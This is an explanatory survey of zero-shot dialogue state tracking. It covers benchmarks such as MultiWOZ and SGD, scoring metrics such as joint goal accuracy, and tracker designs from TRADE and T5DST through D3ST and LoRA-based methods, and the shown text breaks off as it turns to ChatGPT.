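# Zero-shot generalisation of language models to unseen task domains, and where their errors concentrate

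## What does it mean for a domain, a slot or a value to be unseen?

Dialogue state tracking is the part of a task-oriented assistant that works out what the user wants. After every user turn, the tracker records all the user's requirements so far in a fixed format, and other software uses that record to search a database or make a booking. The record includes details such as the area and number of nights for a hotel, or the pickup point, destination and time for a taxi.

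Early trackers handled only the requirements that their builders had listed in advance, and they needed labelled conversations for each one. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) calls this an "ontology bottleneck", where the ontology is the full list of permitted requirements and values. Connecting a new restaurant or airline service typically required new annotated training data. Services change faster than people can annotate conversations about them, so since 2019 researchers have measured how trackers perform in domains for which they have no labelled examples. A language model faces much the same problem when it fills in the arguments of an unfamiliar software tool, but researchers have measured the problem for longer in dialogue state tracking, and most of the vocabulary comes from that field.

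### One conversation, four states

Suppose a visitor to a city is typing to an assistant. In her first turn she asks for somewhere cheap to stay in the north, with parking. The assistant suggests a place named Linden House and mentions that it has free internet. In her second turn she accepts, and asks for a booking for two people for three nights from Friday. In the third she wants a taxi from the hotel to the Playhouse at 18:45. In the fourth she moves the taxi to 19:00. The correct record after each turn, which is the dialogue state, looks like this:

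| Slot | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hotel: area | north | north | north | north |
| hotel: price range | cheap | cheap | cheap | cheap |
| hotel: parking | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| hotel: name | none | Linden House | Linden House | Linden House |
| hotel: people | none | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| hotel: nights | none | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| hotel: day | none | Friday | Friday | Friday |
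| hotel: type | none | none | none | none |
| hotel: stars | none | none | none | none |
| hotel: internet | none | none | none | none |
| taxi: departure | none | none | Linden House | Linden House |
| taxi: destination | none | none | Playhouse | Playhouse |
| taxi: leave at | none | none | 18:45 | 19:00 |
| taxi: arrive by | none | none | none | none |

A domain is one kind of task, such as booking a hotel or booking a taxi. A slot is one piece of information that a domain needs, such as the hotel's area, and its value set is the set of values it may take. The hotel's parking slot takes yes or no, and its price range slot takes cheap, moderate or expensive. Slots with a short fixed list like these are categorical. The hotel's name and the taxi's destination are open slots, which accept any text. Papers differ on how to classify slots that take numbers. *Towards Scalable Multi-Domain Conversational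 Agents* (Rastogi, Zang and colleagues, 2019) gives the number of people as an example of a categorical slot, while *Zero-Shot Dialogue State Tracking via Cross-Task Transfer* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) handles number slots as open text in one of its two datasets. A domain's schema is the written description of its slots, what each one means and which values the categorical ones may take.

Most values in the table's first column are "none", which means the slot is empty. A slot can be empty because its domain has not come up, like the taxi's destination in turn 1, or because the user is discussing the domain but has not mentioned that detail, like the hotel's stars. The internet slot is easy to fill by mistake, but it stays empty because the assistant brought up the free internet and the visitor never asked for it. If the visitor had said that any number of stars would do, the value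 would be "dontcare". *Transferable Multi-Domain State Generator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Wu, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a separate outcome from "none".

The state is cumulative. In turn 4 it still includes Friday, which the visitor typed two turns earlier, and the new taxi time has replaced the old one. A tracker must also take some values from earlier turns, such as the hotel's name when the visitor asks for a taxi from "the hotel". *Zero-shot Generalization in Dialog State Tracking through Generative Question Answering* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2021) defines the task formally. Let S be the set of slots. After turn t, the tracker receives the conversation so far, Cₜ, and must produce the state Bₜ, which pairs each slot s in S with its value at that point. The paper's model answers one question per slot, so with 30 slots it gives 30 answers at every turn, most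 of them "none".

### Unseen in what respect?

The mildest kind of novelty is a new value in a slot that appeared in the training data. If Linden House opened last month, no training conversation contains its name. A tracker that chooses from a list of names in the training data cannot get this right, but one that copies words from the conversation can. Copying fails when the user's wording differs from the correct value. Wu and colleagues give the example of a price slot where the correct value is "cheap" but the user may have typed "economical" or "inexpensive".

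A known slot can also appear in a new domain. For example, a tracker may have learned what a departure point is from conversations about trains and then have to find one for a taxi. It can reuse that concept, but it still has to assign the value to the right domain when a conversation involves both.

A tracker can carry over less from training when the slot is new. If only hotels have a parking slot and hotels are missing from training, the tracker has never seen a labelled example of someone wanting to park. It has the slot's name or description, plus whatever it learned about parking from general text before training on dialogues. Wu and colleagues, whose 2019 model made little use of general text, called the setting "extremely challenging" when none of the new domain's slots occur in training.

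A new value set is easier to overlook, because the slot may look familiar. Rastogi and colleagues give the example of a gender slot, which may take "male" or "female" in one service, "M" or "F" in another, and "he" or "she" in a third. They also show two flight services that record the same conversation differently, one with a slot for the number of stops and the other with a yes/no slot for direct flights only. If a traveller asks for a direct flight, the tracker has to record 0 for the first service and "true" for the second, so it must read the permitted values as well as understand the request.

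A new domain usually combines all of these. The tracker must also decide whether the user is talking about the new domain and which of its slots are still empty.

Zero-shot testing means testing without labelled examples from the target domain, but papers differ in how strictly they apply this condition. Li and colleagues train on the other domains of their dataset and withhold the target's slots and dialogues. They contrast this with 2020 work by Campagna and colleagues, who also called their models zero-shot but trained them on synthetic conversations in the target domain, an approach that requires that domain's full list of slots and values. Lin and colleagues are stricter than either in one respect, because they train on question-answering data and use no dialogue state labels from any domain.

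### The two benchmarks

Most of the numbers in this field come from two datasets. The first, *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018), contains 10,438 written conversations between two people, one playing a tourist and the other a clerk at an information centre. The tourist received a goal in plain language, such as finding a four-star hotel in the centre and then a restaurant in the same area. The clerk typed the tourist's requirements into a web form to query a database, and the form's contents supplied the dialogue state. This method is called Wizard of Oz because a hidden human does the machine's job. The conversations span seven domains, and 7,032 of them involve at least two.

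Two of the seven domains, hospital and police, have few dialogues and appear only in the training part, so Wu and colleagues dropped them. Nearly all later work uses the remaining five, which have 30 domain-slot pairs and more than 4,500 possible values. Li and colleagues count 11 of the 30 slots as categorical, nine as open, five as numbers and five as times. The zero-shot test on MultiWOZ is a leave-one-domain-out test: a model is trained on four domains and tested on the fifth, with each domain held out in turn. Because one conversation can cover several domains, the same text may appear in training with only the held-out domain's labels missing.

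How new the held-out domain is depends a great deal on which one it is. The slot lists that Wu and colleagues give make this easy to check:

| Held-out domain | Slots | Slot names found in no other domain |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 10 | parking, nights, stars, internet |
| Restaurant | 7 | food, time |
| Train | 6 | – |
| Taxi | 4 | – |
| Attraction | 3 | – |

Comparing slot names can overstate or understate how familiar a held-out domain is. Hotels and attractions both have a "type" slot, but its values are hotel and guesthouse for hotels and categories such as museum for attractions, so holding out either domain produces new values under an old name. The restaurant domain's "time" slot is new mainly in name, since trains and taxis also have slots for times.

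Other teams have corrected MultiWOZ's labels several times, so scores on different versions are not directly comparable. According to *A Zero-Shot Open-Vocabulary Pipeline for Dialogue Understanding* (2024), version 2.1 is the most widely used and version 2.4 the most stable.

The second dataset, Schema-Guided Dialogue (SGD), comes from Rastogi and colleagues at Google, who designed it around unseen services from the start. Two programs, one playing the user and the other the assistant, generated outlines of conversations, which crowd workers rewrote as natural language while keeping the slot values word for word. The training set has 16,142 dialogues and 214 slots, while MultiWOZ's has 8,438 dialogues. SGD also distinguishes services from domains, which MultiWOZ does not. A domain such as flights may contain several services, each representing one company's interface with its own schema.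 A test conversation can therefore involve a new service in a familiar domain or an entirely new domain. The tracker receives each schema as input, so a single model can attempt an unseen service by using the descriptions in its schema.

Training covers 26 services in 16 domains, and the full dataset covers 45 services in 20. The four domains missing from training are Alarm, Messaging, Payment and Train. Lin and colleagues also list Buses, but the dataset's own table shows bus dialogues in the training set, and only the bus service is new at test time. Rastogi and colleagues also made sure that a considerable fraction of the test values never occur in training. *PyTOD* (2025) finds that 77% of test dialogues involve a schema absent from training, and reports results separately for seen and unseen services.

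Both datasets remain in use. *ESAinsTOD* (2026) evaluates tracking on MultiWOZ, and *DarwinTOD* (2026) includes SGD among its benchmarks.

### Scoring a state

The standard measure is joint goal accuracy (JGA), the share of turns at which the whole predicted state is exactly right. With N turns in the test set, true states Bₜ and predicted states B′ₜ,

JGA = (number of turns t at which B′ₜ = Bₜ) / N

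An empty slot has to come out empty for the two to match. Suppose a tracker handles the Linden House conversation well apart from two slips. From turn 2 onwards it records that the visitor wants internet, because the assistant mentioned it. In turn 4 it fails to update the taxi and leaves 18:45 in place. Only turn 1 is then exactly right, so JGA is 1 in 4. Other ways of scoring the same predictions give very different numbers:

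| Measure | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JGA over all 30 slots | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| JGA over the service under discussion | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| JGA over taxi slots, every turn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Slot accuracy | 30/30 | 29/30 | 29/30 | 28/30 | 96.7% |
| Average goal accuracy | 3/3 | 7/7 | 10/10 | 9/10 | 97.5% |
| The same, counting spurious values | 3/3 | 7/8 | 10/11 | 9/12 | 88.4% |

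JGA is severe because the chances of getting each slot right multiply. If each of 30 slots is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole state is right 0.99³⁰ of the time, or about 74%. At 95% per slot, it is right about 21% of the time. Dey, Kummara and Desarkar (2022), in *Towards Fair Evaluation of Dialogue State Tracking*, measured Wu and colleagues' model at 96.96% slot accuracy, the share of all slots with the right value, including empty ones. If errors were independent, JGA would be about 40%, but they measured 48.86%. The measured figure is higher because errors cluster in the same turns, and JGA counts a turn with three wrong slots the same as a turn with one.

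Slot accuracy is not very informative, because most slots are empty most of the time. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found in *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking* (2022) that about 85% of MultiWOZ test dialogues use fewer than 12 of the 30 slots. Dey and colleagues calculated that a tracker that predicts nothing would still score about 81%.

One argument for JGA's all-or-nothing scoring is that a taxi booked for the wrong time is a failed booking even if every other slot is right. But JGA may be too harsh, because the state is cumulative and one old mistake can make every later turn count as wrong, as with the internet slot above. The survey *Do you follow me?* (2022) calls the measure potentially "too penalizing" for this reason. Dey and colleagues asked 11 people whether they were satisfied with one tracker's record of 100 conversations.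 Their answers had a correlation of 0.33 with JGA and 0.37 with the researchers' own more forgiving measure, so neither follows human judgement closely. *PyTOD* adds a stricter version of JGA, in which a turn counts as correct only if every earlier turn of the same task was also correct, because a tracker that drops a slot it once had may force the user to repeat herself.

SGD's official JGA is more lenient than MultiWOZ's in two ways. It gives partial credit for near matches in open slots, and it counts only the services active in the current turn. *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (2019), the report on a competition that used SGD, gives both as reasons why scores on SGD were higher than on other datasets. Under the second rule, the spurious internet value no longer counts as an error once the conversation moves on to the taxi, so the example's JGA doubles to 50%. JGA scores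 from SGD and MultiWOZ are therefore not directly comparable.

Average goal accuracy is more lenient. For each turn, it takes the slots that have a value in the true state and computes the fraction the tracker got right, then averages these fractions over all turns. It ignores spurious values, so the invented tracker scores 97.5% despite its internet mistake. Dey and colleagues suggest dividing instead by the number of slot-value pairs that appear in either the true or the predicted state, which lowers the score to 88.4%.

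Papers also compute average goal accuracy differently. Rastogi and colleagues allow partial matches on SGD but require exact ones on MultiWOZ. *Beyond More Context* (2025) averages within each turn first, as in the table; pooling all the filled slots would give 29 out of 30, or 96.7%. That paper finds average goal accuracy often saturated and analyses mainly JGA. JGA can also unexpectedly be the higher of the two. For SGD's Alarm domain, Rastogi and colleagues report a JGA of 57.7% for their baseline and an average goal accuracy of 1.8%. A turn with filled slots that is entirely right gets full marks on both measures, so the difference must come from turns where the true state was empty and the baseline correctly predicted nothing. JGA counts those turns as correct, while average goal accuracy excludes them.

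Zero-shot results on MultiWOZ normally give a JGA for the held-out domain's slots alone. Lin and colleagues warn that the average of these scores over the five domains is not comparable with the JGA of a model trained and tested on all domains together. One reason is that a tracker is more likely to get every slot right when there are fewer of them. At 95% per slot, again assuming independence, the four taxi slots are all right 81% of the time and the ten hotel slots 60% of the time, against 21% for the full 30. The score also depends on which turns are counted. The invented tracker gets 75% on the taxi domain if every turn counts, because it correctly left the taxi slots empty before the visitor mentioned a taxi, but 50% if counting starts at her request.

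Kim and colleagues report that a single model trained on all five domains has a JGA of 52% over the full state. Its per-domain scores range from 49% for hotels to 72% for trains, with an average of 62%. Whenever the full state is right, the hotel slots are right too, so the hotel score would be at least 52% if it counted every turn. The per-domain scores must therefore be calculated on a different set of turns, as well as on fewer slots.

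## How does a model trained on some domains fill slots in another?

Since 2019, researchers have made trackers less dependent on predefined lists in several steps. Copying words from the conversation let a tracker produce values absent from its training data. Written descriptions of each slot gave it information about slots it had not seen in training. Later work changed what the tracker trains on, how much of the schema it receives at once, and how much of the underlying language model is updated during training.

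### Copying a value out of the conversation

TRADE, the 2019 model by Wu and colleagues, writes each slot's value word by word instead of choosing it from a list. One network turns the recent conversation into a sequence of vectors, and a second generates values from them. A small classifier, the slot gate, predicts whether the slot has a value. Every domain uses the same three components, so examples of train bookings update the weights later used for taxis. Only the generator's starting point, the sum of a learned domain vector and a learned slot vector, differs from slot to slot. At every turn the generator runs 30 times, once for each domain-slot pair in MultiWOZ.

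For each word it writes, the generator computes two probability distributions. P_vocab covers the words in a fixed vocabulary, and P_history covers the words in the conversation so far. TRADE mixes them:

P_final(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × P_history(w)

The network recomputes p_gen, a number between 0 and 1, for every word. Suppose the generator is filling in the hotel's name and p_gen is 0.2. "Linden" is not in the vocabulary, so its P_vocab is 0. If its P_history is 0.9, its final probability is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the tracker can write a name that never occurred in training. If a visitor types "inexpensive", p_gen needs to be high, because the correct value, "cheap", has to come from the vocabulary. Wu and colleagues chose the mixture because copying alone cannot handle such cases, and a hard switch between copying and generating usually needs extra training labels.

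TRADE's slot gate has three outcomes: "none", "dontcare", or use the generated value. In the first two cases, TRADE discards the generator's output.

Copying helps with new values but does little for new slots, because a slot's vector gets most of its meaning from training on that slot. Wu and colleagues held out the hotel domain and looked at turns where the slots had values. The tracker carried over the slots for people, area, price range and day, which other domains also have, but it could hardly track parking, internet or stars. They also compared the slot vectors after training on all five domains. A few pairs were close together, such as departure and destination, but most were far apart, since the generator uses them only to tell slots from one another. Such a vector gives the generator very little information about a slot it has not trained on.

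### Putting the slot into words

A pretrained language model has learned roughly what parking is from general text, and it can use that knowledge if the tracker passes it the slot as ordinary words. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021) did this with a tracker called T5DST in *Leveraging Slot Descriptions for Zero-Shot Cross-Domain Dialogue State Tracking*. They fine-tuned T5-small, a Google language model with 60 million parameters, by continuing its training on labelled examples of the task. The input is the conversation followed by the name or description of one slot, and the output is that slot's value or "none". T5DST has no separate copying mechanism or slot gate, so the language model does both jobs.

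The team tried the bare slot name and five other wordings in MultiWOZ's leave-one-domain-out test. The scores are averages over the five held-out domains, with the standard deviation over three runs:

| Wording | Example for the hotel's stars | Average JGA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Slot name | hotel-stars | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| Description by human annotators | star rating of the hotel | 33.1 ± 0.2 |
| Name put into a template | stars of the hotel | 33.4 ± 1.4 |
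| Template with permitted values | stars of the hotel is 0 or 1 or 2 … | 32.9 ± 0.5 |
| Question | what is the stars of the hotel that the user is interested in? | 34.2 ± 0.6 |
| Template with type of value | number of stars of the hotel | 35.2 ± 0.6 |

Human-written descriptions did no better than bare names. Lin and colleagues suspect this is because annotators were inconsistent. One wrote "area to search for attractions" and another "area or place of the restaurant" for essentially the same slot. Listing the permitted values had mixed effects. With restaurants held out, it raised accuracy on the area slot from 68% to 82% but lowered it on food, an open slot in their setup, from 41% to 26%.

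Only the wording that names the type of value clearly outperformed the bare slot name. "Number of stars" resembles "number of people", which appears in other domains, so the tracker can treat the new slot like one it was trained on. About half of the average gain over bare names came from the train-travel domain. The method requires a slot of the same type in the training data. In MultiWOZ, the only yes/no slots are the hotel's parking and internet, so a tracker trained without the hotel domain has no examples of that type.

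Li and colleagues, also in 2021, turned every slot into a full question written by hand and used GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Each training example consists of the conversation, then the question, then the answer. Training maximises

P(value, question | dialogue) = P(value | question, dialogue) × P(question | dialogue)

The first factor is the tracking itself. The second is predicting the question, which the tracker never has to do because the developer always supplies it. Li and colleagues include this second factor because they expect the extra task to improve the model's internal representation of the question. With all five domains in training, it raised JGA slightly, from 49.6% to 50.8%. Pretraining mattered much more. The model without the second factor fell from 49.6% to 39.3% when it started from random weights instead of pretrained ones.

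In the zero-shot test, full questions gave a JGA 6% higher than short labels made of a domain and a slot name. Questions had a smaller advantage with T5DST, probably partly because the two teams treated the names differently. MultiWOZ calls the departure time "leaveAt" for both trains and taxis, so a tracker can do well on one by memorising the name from the other. Li and colleagues wanted to remove this help, reasoning that a new service is unlikely to reuse existing names word for word, so their short labels used synonyms, such as "Pick Up Time" for the taxi. The T5DST comparison kept the original names. The two experiments also used different language models, and T5DST's questions came from a template, so the names may not account for the whole difference.

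A larger language model helped more when the domain was new. Replacing the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with the 355-million-parameter version raised JGA by 1.6 points when the training data covered all domains, but by an average of 4.8 points on held-out domains. This fits the idea that a tracker relies on its general knowledge of language when it has no examples of a slot.

### Training on questions instead of conversations

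Once every slot is written as a question, a tracker can in principle learn to fill slots from data unrelated to hotel booking. Lin and colleagues, who also built T5DST, tested this with TransferQA, a T5-large model trained on eight question-answering datasets and no dialogue states. They argue that MultiWOZ, despite its 113,556 annotated turns, has too few slots for this purpose, with only 30. In question-answering data, nearly every question asks for something different, so each works like a new slot.

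Six of the datasets, with about 560,000 training questions in total, are extractive, meaning that each answer is a phrase in the accompanying passage. The other two, with about 94,000 questions, are multiple-choice. TransferQA puts both kinds into one text format, with a prefix that states the question type, then the question, any choices, and the passage. For dialogue state tracking, the conversation replaces the passage.

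TransferQA fills categorical slots using two rounds of questions. The first round treats every slot as if it were open. If the answer is "none", the slot stays empty. If a categorical slot gets any other answer, the tracker discards that answer and repeats the question in multiple-choice form, with the permitted values as the choices. For hotel parking, the first round only has to establish whether the visitor has expressed a wish about parking, and the second selects yes or no.

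The awkward part is teaching the model to answer "none". Reading-comprehension questions usually have an answer, whereas by the team's count 55% of the slots in their MultiWOZ evaluation should be empty. Lin and colleagues therefore set the rate of artificial unanswerable questions at 30% and made them in two ways:

- **Negative questions** pair a passage with a question from a different passage. If the passage is about a river and the question is about the date of a battle, the correct answer is "none". This imitates a slot in a domain that has not come up.
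- **Truncated passages** keep the original question but cut the passage off before the first sentence that contains the answer. The question is on topic and still has no answer, which imitates a detail that the user has not yet mentioned.

Removing the truncated passages lowered the average JGA only from 35.8% to 35.6%. Removing the negative questions as well lowered it to 23.7% and cut the taxi domain's score by about half. The second drop is fairly strong evidence that negative questions help. The first comparison is a poor test of truncation, because truncated passages made up only one in twenty of the artificial unanswerable questions, or about 1.5% of the training data. Even so, they seem to have helped in the train domain, where JGA fell from 36.7% to 32.2% without them. The overall share of unanswerable questions also has to be limited, because too many make the tracker answer "none"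 too often.

TransferQA's average of 35.8% is close to the 35.2% of the best T5DST version, which was trained on labelled conversations from four other domains. This doesn't show that question-answering data is as useful as dialogue data, because TransferQA used T5-large, which has 770 million parameters, about thirteen times as many as the T5-small model behind T5DST, and the two were tested on different versions of MultiWOZ. Li and colleagues tried training their model on one question-answering dataset, SQuAD 2.0, before the dialogue data, and found no significant benefit. Question-answering data may help less once a tracker trains on real conversations, or one dataset may not be varied enough.

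### Reading the whole schema at once

Asking one question per slot is slow, and most of the answers are "none". Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2022) argue in *Description-Driven Task-Oriented Dialog Modeling* that this method also makes spurious values more likely. Their tracker, D3ST, gives T5 all the slot descriptions together with the conversation, and T5 generates the whole state in one pass.

Each description has a number, and each permitted value of a categorical slot has a letter. Part of a hotel schema might go in like this:

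0: area of the hotel 0a) north 0b) south; 1: name of the hotel; 2: parking facility at the hotel 2a) yes 2b) no

The conversation follows the slot descriptions in the input. If the visitor has asked for parking in the north, the output pairs slot 0 with value 0a and slot 2 with value 2a. D3ST leaves out empty slots, such as the name slot here, instead of writing "none". It still writes the values of open slots as text. The schema also describes intents, which are things a user may want to do, such as searching for or booking a hotel, and D3ST picks those by number too.

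The numbering is random and changes with every training example. If parking were always number 2, the model could memorise that and ignore the description, a shortcut that would not work on a new schema. Zhao and colleagues gave every slot its own lettered values because, when several slots shared one set of labels for "true" and "false", the model sometimes failed to identify which slot a label referred to.

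D3ST generates the whole dialogue state in one pass, and this did not reduce accuracy on the Schema-Guided Dialogue (SGD) benchmark. Its 220-million-parameter version reached a joint goal accuracy (JGA) of 72.9%, against 71.8% for a 2021 tracker of the same size by Lee, Cheng and Ostendorf that generated each slot's value separately. D3ST's largest version, with 11 billion parameters, reached 86.4%.

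Zhao and colleagues then checked whether the model was using the meaning of the descriptions at all. They retrained D3ST with slot names in place of descriptions, and again with the letters of each name scrambled. These are the JGA scores of the largest version:

| Text given for each slot | MultiWOZ 2.4 (%) | SGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 75.9 | 86.4 |
| Slot name | 75.4 | 79.7 |
| Scrambled slot name | 73.6 | 64.8 |

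This MultiWOZ test uses the same slots in training and testing, so the model could memorise which meaningless string went with which slot, and scrambling the slot names lowered its score by only 2.3 points. On SGD, where most test dialogues involve a new schema, scrambling lowered the score by 21.6 points, and even with readable slot names the model scored 6.7 points lower than with descriptions. A good score on familiar slots therefore does not show that a tracker understands their descriptions. The model still scored 64.8% on SGD with scrambled names, probably helped by the services it had trained on and by slot names that recur across services.

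### Hotel parking without hotels in training

The running example shows what a better description can and cannot provide. Suppose a tracker has trained on the other four MultiWOZ domains, and the visitor's first request is for a cheap place to stay in the north with parking. The parking slot should now be "yes".

TRADE starts its generator from the vector for "hotel" plus the vector for "parking". Both began as general-purpose word vectors, but no training example has used either to produce a value. The generator cannot copy "yes" from her message, because the word is not there. Its vocabulary contains "yes", but none of the four training domains has a yes/no slot, so it has never had to write the word as a value. The slot gate depends on the same untrained starting point. The area slot is much easier, because restaurant and attraction examples have trained the vector for "area" and the word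 "north" is in her message.

D3ST has more information to use, because it receives the phrase "parking facility at the hotel" with the choices yes and no. T5's general training lets it connect this phrase to "with parking". Fine-tuning on the other domains has taught it to match requests to descriptions and pick a lettered option, as it does for a restaurant's price range. It can therefore choose 2a even though "yes" was never a correct value in training.

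It still lacks any example of how yes/no slots work. People rarely say "yes" to parking; they mention parking, and the mention counts as a yes. The internet slot is trickier. Zhao and colleagues suggest "whether the hotel has internet" as a natural description of it. When the assistant says that Linden House has free internet, the literal answer is yes, but the correct value is still "none", because the state records the user's wishes and not facts about the hotel. The description leaves this out, so a tracker has to learn the convention from other domains, or the developer has to add it to the description. SGD's training data might help, since it includes yes/no slots, such as whether a flight must be direct.

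### Rewording the description

Relying on descriptions creates a new weakness, because two developers will describe the same slot differently. A 2022 benchmark called SGD-X measures the effect of this with five rewritten versions of every schema in SGD. Researchers train a tracker on the original schemas and test it with each of the rewritten ones. According to *Span-Selective Linear Attention Transformers for Effective and Robust Schema-Guided Dialogue State Tracking* (2023), the first version is closest in style to the original and the fifth is furthest from it. The rewriting took more than 400 annotators and a month of work, as *Grounding Description-Driven Dialogue State Trackers with Knowledge-Seeking Turns* (2023) reports, and dialogue experts curated the results.

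Two of the best schema-driven trackers of the time lost significant accuracy on SGD-X, according to the summary in *Zero-Shot Generalizable End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialog System using Context Summarization and Domain Schema* (2023). The slots mean the same thing in every version, so the loss must come from the wording. Some of what looks like understanding on SGD may therefore be familiarity with the style of its descriptions. D3ST's random numbering does not prevent this, since it stops the model from memorising numbers but not phrases. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless tested D3ST on SGD-X and count robustness among its strengths.

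One remedy is to train on more varied wordings. *More Robust Schema-Guided Dialogue State Tracking via Tree-Based Paraphrase Ranking* (2023) adds paraphrased descriptions to the training data of D3ST and a simplified T5DST. *Grounding Description-Driven Dialogue State Trackers with Knowledge-Seeking Turns* instead adds turns from the dialogue corpus to D3ST's prompt, which gives the model information beyond the description.

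*Show, Don't Tell* (2022) replaces descriptions with a demonstration, a short example conversation with its slots filled in. For parking, the example might have a guest asking for a room with a parking space, followed by the value "yes". That would supply the convention missing from D3ST's description. The paper concludes that demonstrations outperform descriptions. Although the developer needs to write only one demonstration, it is a labelled example from the target domain, so under a strict definition a tracker that receives it is no longer working zero-shot.

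### Small trained additions to a frozen model

T5DST, TransferQA and D3ST fine-tune the whole language model. When the training data covers only a few domains, this risks overfitting to them and damaging general knowledge the model would need to fill a new slot. Several recent trackers therefore freeze the language model, or most of it, and train a small set of added parameters.

*Zero-Shot Cross-Domain Dialogue State Tracking via Dual Low-Rank Adaptation* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to change the design. T5 processes text in layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every token (a word or part of a word) take in information from the others. A slot description is typically 10 to 20 tokens long, while the conversation often reaches 300 or 400. In an example from T5DST, the last layer paid less attention to the description than the first did. One example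 does not show how often this happens, but a tracker that stops using the description partway through its layers will have difficulty filling a slot it knows only from that description.

*Prompter* (2023), by Aksu, Kan and Chen, turns a slot's description into a set of extra vectors, called a prefix, and inserts them into every layer's attention. Because the prefix comes from the description, *Prompter* can also create one for an unseen slot. Luo and colleagues object that prefixes can add noise during training and slow the tracker.

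Their own tracker, DualLoRA, uses low-rank adaptation, a method from *LoRA* (2021). Much of a language model's knowledge sits in large matrices of weights. Low-rank adaptation freezes such a matrix W and learns a correction to it in the form of two thin matrices, A and B. If the layer's input is h, the output changes from Wh to

h′ = Wh + BAh

A reduces the input to a few numbers, and B expands them again. In T5-small, a layer's vectors have 512 numbers, so a 512 × 512 matrix contains 262,144 weights. With a rank of 8, A and B together contain 8,192, about 3% as many. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before when training begins. After training, developers can add BA to W permanently, so the correction takes no extra time to run.

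DualLoRA has one such adapter for the conversation and another for the slot description:

h′ = Wh + BAh + BₚAₚp

Here p is the average of the vectors for the words in the slot's prompt. The last term depends only on the slot, so developers can compute it in advance, although the amount of precomputation grows with the number of domains. DualLoRA adds the description's contribution in every layer, which keeps it from fading without making the input longer.

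Luo and colleagues compared their two-adapter method with T5DST on the same base model. The conversation adapter alone raised average zero-shot joint goal accuracy on MultiWOZ from 36.3% to 37.6%, and adding the description adapter raised it to 38.7%. In the hotel domain, accuracy fell from 20.0% to 18.9%, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the domain's many empty slots and to slots that no other domain has. Keeping a slot's description in view is of limited use if the model was never trained on that kind of slot.

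*HiCoLoRA* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is designed to separate what all domains share from what only some share. Its shared adapter processes the conversation and is meant to capture general patterns, such as how people mention times and places. Its domain-specific adapter consists of several small A and B matrices, which correspond to groups of similar domains and groups of similar slots. Zhang and colleagues form these groups before training by comparing T5's representations of the domain names and slot questions. On MultiWOZ, this produces two groups of domains and three of slots.

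In the lower half of the layers, HiCoLoRA weights these matrices by how closely the input resembles each group. For a new taxi domain, whatever the tracker has learned from trains should count for more than what it has learned from restaurants. In the upper half it simply adds all the groups together, on the theory that those layers combine details into an overall picture of what the user wants. A learned number β between 0 and 1 then mixes the outputs of the two adapters:

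h_final = β × h_shared + (1 − β) × h_specific

HiCoLoRA also initialises its shared adapter from the strongest patterns in the frozen weights, whereas standard low-rank adaptation starts with random numbers in A. It boosts the patterns that resemble its slot groups. This initialisation is meant to disturb less of what the model has already learned.

The full system averaged 40.8% on MultiWOZ's held-out domains, 2.1 points above DualLoRA. Zhang and colleagues then changed one part at a time:

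| Change to HiCoLoRA | Average JGA (%) | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | – |
| Fixed, equal mix of the two adapters | 35.9 | 4.9 |
| Start from the weakest patterns in the frozen weights | 36.3 | 4.5 |
| Swap the treatment of upper and lower layers | 37.4 | 3.4 |
| No grouping by similarity | 37.8 | 3.0 |
| Random start | 38.1 | 2.7 |
| Start from the strongest patterns, ignoring slot groups | 38.9 | 1.9 |

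These differences are large compared with the full system's standard deviation of 0.2 points over five runs, although the ablations used only one random seed. But the losses do not measure how much each part would add to a simpler tracker, because the parts seem to depend on one another. With a fixed mix, HiCoLoRA scores below DualLoRA and slightly below T5DST on the same base model, though both are simpler systems that it grew from.

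The hotel score again hardly changes, staying between 19.3% and 20.4% in every version in the table, while the fixed mix lowers the restaurant and attraction scores by about ten points each. The adapters appear to help mainly by making better use of what domains share, which does little for hotel-specific slots such as parking.

The usual comparison with T5DST also overstates the newer methods' gains. The DualLoRA and HiCoLoRA papers both list the original T5DST at 33.1%, its score with human-written descriptions, although it had reached 35.2% with wording that names the type of value. Both adapter methods also use a different base model, PPTOD-small, which is a version of T5-small with extra training on task-oriented dialogue. Luo and colleagues left SGD's Alarm domain out of their results because that training had already covered it.

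These gains are small compared with those from using a bigger language model. HiCoLoRA's average JGA on MultiWOZ rose from 40.8% to 60.0% when Zhang and colleagues applied it to Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta. With Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the average reached 62.0%, and the hotel score more than doubled, to 44%.

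## How does a general-purpose model track a domain from its description alone?

Every tracker described so far learned its task from labelled examples, either from other dialogue domains or from question-answering data. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT can attempt the task without them. The developer writes a prompt that lists the slots and explains what to do, and the model returns their values.

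A general-purpose model can track a domain from its description because of instruction tuning, a stage of training that follows the initial one on raw text. *ESAinsTOD* explains that each training example consists of an instruction in ordinary language, an input and the right output, and that the instructions cover many tasks, such as summarising, translating and answering questions. In 2021, researchers tested two early instruction-tuned models, FLAN and T0, on whole types of task left out of their training data. Both did much better on these tasks than similar models without instruction tuning. Dialogue state tracking can be another such unfamiliar task for an instruction-tuned model.

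### A prompt in plain language

Heck, Lubis and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT for Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracking*, gave this task to the free web version of ChatGPT in January 2023, when it ran on a GPT-3.5 model. They applied a strict version of the zero-shot condition, with no examples, no formal schema and no further training. All five MultiWOZ domains were new to ChatGPT, whereas in the usual leave-one-domain-out test a tracker has already trained on four of them.

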